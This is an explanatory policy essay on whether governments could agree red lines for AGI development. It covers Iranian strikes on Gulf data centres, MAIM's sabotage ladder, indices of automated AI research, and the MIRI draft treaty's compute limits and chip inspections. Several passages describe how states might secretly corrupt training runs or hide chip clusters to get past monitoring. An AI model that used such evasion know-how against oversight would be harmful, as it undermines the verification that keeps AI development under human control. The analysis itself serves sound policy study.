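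Iran kept attacking and threatening technology companies. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that a later strike damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and that in July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September. A government that wanted to disable a rival's cluster for months might therefore need nothing more advanced than drones, at least if the site was within range and poorly defended.

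Iran did threaten an AI site by name. On 1 April it listed eighteen technology companies as legitimate targets, including the Emirati AI company G42, which Asia Society describes as the only non-American company on the list. Two days later an Iranian spokesman threatened G42's Stargate AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI is due to use. The newsletter Memorandum calls this the first time Iran had singled out a particular data centre for destruction.

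Preventing AGI was an unlikely motive for this threat, even though the cluster had not yet opened. According to Epoch's figures, the campus had no operating AI chips in April, and the first were due in December. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and its list also named companies such as Apple. The campus in Abu Dhabi would also have been a poor choice for stopping the United States from building AGI, because the largest American clusters were in Indiana, Ohio and Tennessee.

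## Could governments agree on a line in advance?

Governments could set a threshold themselves instead of relying on a company or a test. One government could announce which AI projects it would attack, or several could negotiate a limit and check that everyone kept to it. The best-known proposal of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), starts with threats, which its supporters hope will lead to negotiation.

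### What would trigger an attack under MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM in 2025, expect that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, because it could not trust the rival to leave it alone afterwards. A rival that lost control of its AI would also be dangerous. They expect states would therefore sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, and that the prospect of sabotage should discourage such bids.

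MAIM's proponents mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion". Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, defending MAIM in AI Frontiers, define this as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. According to MIRI, an appendix to the original proposal also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks as critical capabilities.

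The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A state might first corrupt a rival's training run in secret, then launch an open cyberattack, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with small attacks gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker learn whether milder methods work.

At first, states would have to rely largely on spying to detect a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because security at most AI laboratories is very lax. Hendrycks also expects a recursion to take months, which would give rivals time to notice it. The threat of sabotage should then let states demand inspections, so they no longer have to rely on spies.

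### Can a threat work before anyone can check the line?

David Abecassis of MIRI finds this last step circular. A state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but it can get them only if its threat already works. It could threaten something else the rival values, but the rival would have good reason to resist this blackmail.

Abecassis also doubts that the line would give enough warning. Under MAIM, a company could let AI write software on its own, and the same AI might take over AI research soon afterwards. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because training AI to program better also makes it better at AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If the gap turned out to be shorter, they say, governments could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line. That works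 only if the inspections are in place before the recursion starts.

Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, attackers that the victim can identify, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that nuclear deterrence depends on retaliating after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project beforehand. This answers the objection about identifying attackers, since sabotage can delay a project even if nobody knows who did it. But it makes the missing red line more serious, because a state has to recognise the project before it does any harm, whereas the victim of a nuclear attack knows that it has happened.

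Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection from Rehman and colleagues, that a state halting its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja would therefore tie the most severe threats to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so that a state could avoid attack and still develop AI in other ways. The line then has to leave the rival enough valuable AI work that it would rather stay within the line than risk losing that work to sabotage.

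Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a red line must be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but is still somewhat deterred. In both examples, however, the defender can see the aircraft or feel the damage. Vagueness about how a government would respond is a smaller problem than doubt about whether anything has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that threatening sabotage over "vacuous thresholds like 'AGI'" would not work.

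If all other communication failed, they expect the rival to learn from the first acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. The rival might not infer this from a small cyberattack, because governments already hack each other constantly. In two kinds of tabletop exercise that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides' projects continued, but more slowly. If this happened in reality, sabotage would become routine and a rival would learn little from one more attack.

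Delaney estimates that MAIM has about a 25 per cent chance of slowing AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three estimates, all based on his personal judgement: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American lead in superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then attack hard enough to cause such a delay, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. He therefore takes the fear behind MAIM seriously but still thinks the scheme would probably fail.

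### AI research without people

A red line against AI research done without people should be easier to hold than one set at a test score, because the difference between some people and none is a difference in kind, like the difference between some gas and none in Schelling's example.

In practice, people are likely to stop doing AI research gradually. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development its model, Claude, "leads", and reported that the share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads", so even a score of 100 per cent would not show that people had left the process.

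A simple formula shows why the final stages matter most. Let f be the share of research work that AI takes over, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and let s be how many times faster AI does that work. If the tasks follow one another and nothing else causes delay, research as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

The table assumes that AI works twenty times as fast as people.

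| Share of the work AI has taken over | Overall speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 16.8 times |
| 100% | 20 times |

Real research would speed up less than this if experiments had to wait for computers. Anthropic's 26 per cent is also not quite the same as f, because Claude helps with work it does not lead.

Even so, the table shows a weakness in the line. A company could stay at 99 per cent by keeping a few people to choose projects and approve experiments, and still get more than four-fifths of the full speed. It could truthfully say that people were in charge. If governments set the line at 50 per cent instead, they would have to agree on how to divide research into tasks and who counts as leading each one.

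Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, describes the same weakness in another kind of red line, the threat to retaliate against anyone who attacks a country's AI industry. Specifying which attacks would bring retaliation makes the threat more credible, but an opponent also learns how far it can safely go, when a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. A laboratory would learn the same thing from a limit on AI research. Mueller adds that leaders dislike rigid commitments because they want room to manoeuvre, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.

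Only the company itself can calculate an index like Anthropic's. Anthropic used its own models to rate internal records of who proposed, ran and checked each piece of work. Those models may rate Claude too highly, and replacing them with newer ones could change the score even if the research had not changed. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it claimed to have built an automated research intern, so nobody can compare the two companies on one scale.

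A foreign government could not see the change by satellite. It could steal the records, place a spy among the staff or rely on outside evaluators, but even METR's evaluators found the evidence inside Anthropic ambiguous. The speed of the change is also a problem. If a rival had set its line at 25 per cent in February 2026, Anthropic would have gone from almost nothing to past that line in six months, and the rival would have learned of it from an announcement in September.

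### Why inspection is harder than it was for uranium

In the same Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, so a state can pass off military work as civilian. AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would expose commercial and military secrets.

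Like AI, nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, but it occupies a small part of the economy. IAEA inspectors who visit a power station learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. To check what an AI model is for, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the government uses it.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments make military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. Military systems could run on separate hardware and isolated networks, or carry technical markers that civilian systems lack. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce these standards, and companies might join to win government contracts. Vaynman and Volpe cite long-range rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they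 had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos while the launchers stayed above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

This might help governments count weapons that use AI, but it would do much less to prevent a war over AGI. The development a rival fears could happen in a company's ordinary data centre, before anyone has put the AI into a weapon.

### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence until people could build it safely, possibly for decades. Unlike MAIM, their agreement would draw the line well below the level of today's most advanced AI.

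| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the training run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper figure is a tenth of the European Union's reporting threshold. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much compute as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, since the draft restricts training and research.

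It would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips in a monitored facility. This would help enforce the limit on training compute. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who hid a hundred such clusters and linked them efficiently could reach 10²⁴ in a week, so the coalition would also have to find existing chips and track new ones from the factory.

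The coalition would look for chips through company reports, records of chip sales, electricity use, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and spying. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

Better algorithms would weaken a limit on compute alone, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part to verify, because a researcher can develop an idea without a large cluster.

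The draft treaty avoids part of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. It would ban all large training runs, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a run was civilian or military. They would still need access to military computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

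The coalition would first enforce the limits with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt a country's work on superintelligence if necessary. These measures might work against a smaller country. But the United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and if they accused each other, no higher authority could settle the dispute. Each would have to act on its own reading of the evidence.

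### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel prizewinners, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026. The call left the choice of lines to governments but suggested several, such as bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on AI that can copy itself without human control. Most of its examples are dangerous uses or behaviours, which rival governments could reject without deciding how powerful each other's AI may become.

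The United States and China have since taken a more modest first step. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the work had begun. The Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes him as expecting the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). In these announcements, the two governments did not name a capability that either country must not develop.

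The two governments do not use the same name for the subject. The United States calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and President Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". American officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the term is useless for naming a line that nobody has yet crossed.

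The incident channel also needs a threshold. The China specialist Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share with each other. He suggests an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

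Governments can agree on a threshold for calling each other much more easily than on a threshold for war, because a false alarm does little harm. Such calls could still help prevent a war. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players wrongly suspected China for a week, and an early call from Beijing might have shortened that period if they had believed it. But a country would have little reason to call others to report that its research was going unusually well.

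### Would an agreed line prevent a war or help to justify one?

The best argument for a line that both sides can check is that a government can then show it has not crossed the line. Fear of a hidden programme can lead a state to attack while the programme is still far from success, and inspections could make that mistake less likely. Inspections also show when a violation is small. In 2019, when Iran exceeded the limits in its nuclear agreement, inspectors could report by how much, and other governments responded without force.

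If a rival crosses an agreed line, a would-be attacker can also show its allies a violation, which is better than a forecast. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually is not, so a government planning a preventive war has an incentive to describe it as something else, such as enforcing a treaty. The Bush administration did this in 2003 by citing Iraq's obligations to inspectors.

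MAIM's defenders see some of this as an advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change until governments can easily justify sabotage to their own people and to other countries. They say that if a rival refused inspections and protected its laboratories against attack, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could justifiably consider going further. But a government might protect its laboratories simply because it feared sabotage. Mazarr recommends that the United States harden and disperse its AI industry for that reason. Such precautions might prevent an attack, but a rival could also cite them to help justify one.

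Whether agreeing on a line reduces the risk of war over violations depends on how much it changes the rival's behaviour. Suppose that the agreement doubles the chance of an attack after a violation. If it also cuts the chance of a violation by more than half, the risk falls. If it cuts that chance by only a quarter, the risk rises by half. The agreement could still be worthwhile even then if it prevented enough attacks on countries that had done nothing wrong.

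A threat today to attack automated AI research would probably do badly on this measure. Laboratories could continue the research by keeping a few people involved, the threatening government could not check, and hawkish officials could cite almost any report of rapid progress as a violation. The MIRI draft would do better because inspectors could count chips, but only as long as both countries thought the agreement was worth observing. Iran no longer thought the nuclear deal was worth observing after the United States left it.

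The danger of a pretext would also be greater for weaker countries. The United States and China each have strong reasons not to bomb the other, whatever a treaty says. A country without nuclear weapons that built a forbidden cluster would have much less protection, and the two great powers might find it convenient to act against it together. An agreement could therefore reduce the risk of war between them but make attacks on weaker countries more likely.

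Mazarr suggests that the United States and China instead formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, so he combines the promises with greater transparency, better intelligence and stronger defences. Inspections would fit this approach too, since a government can use them to reassure a rival without naming a point at which it would attack. Either side could break the promise in a crisis, but it would then have to justify the attack without claiming that the other side had agreed to the rule it was enforcing.
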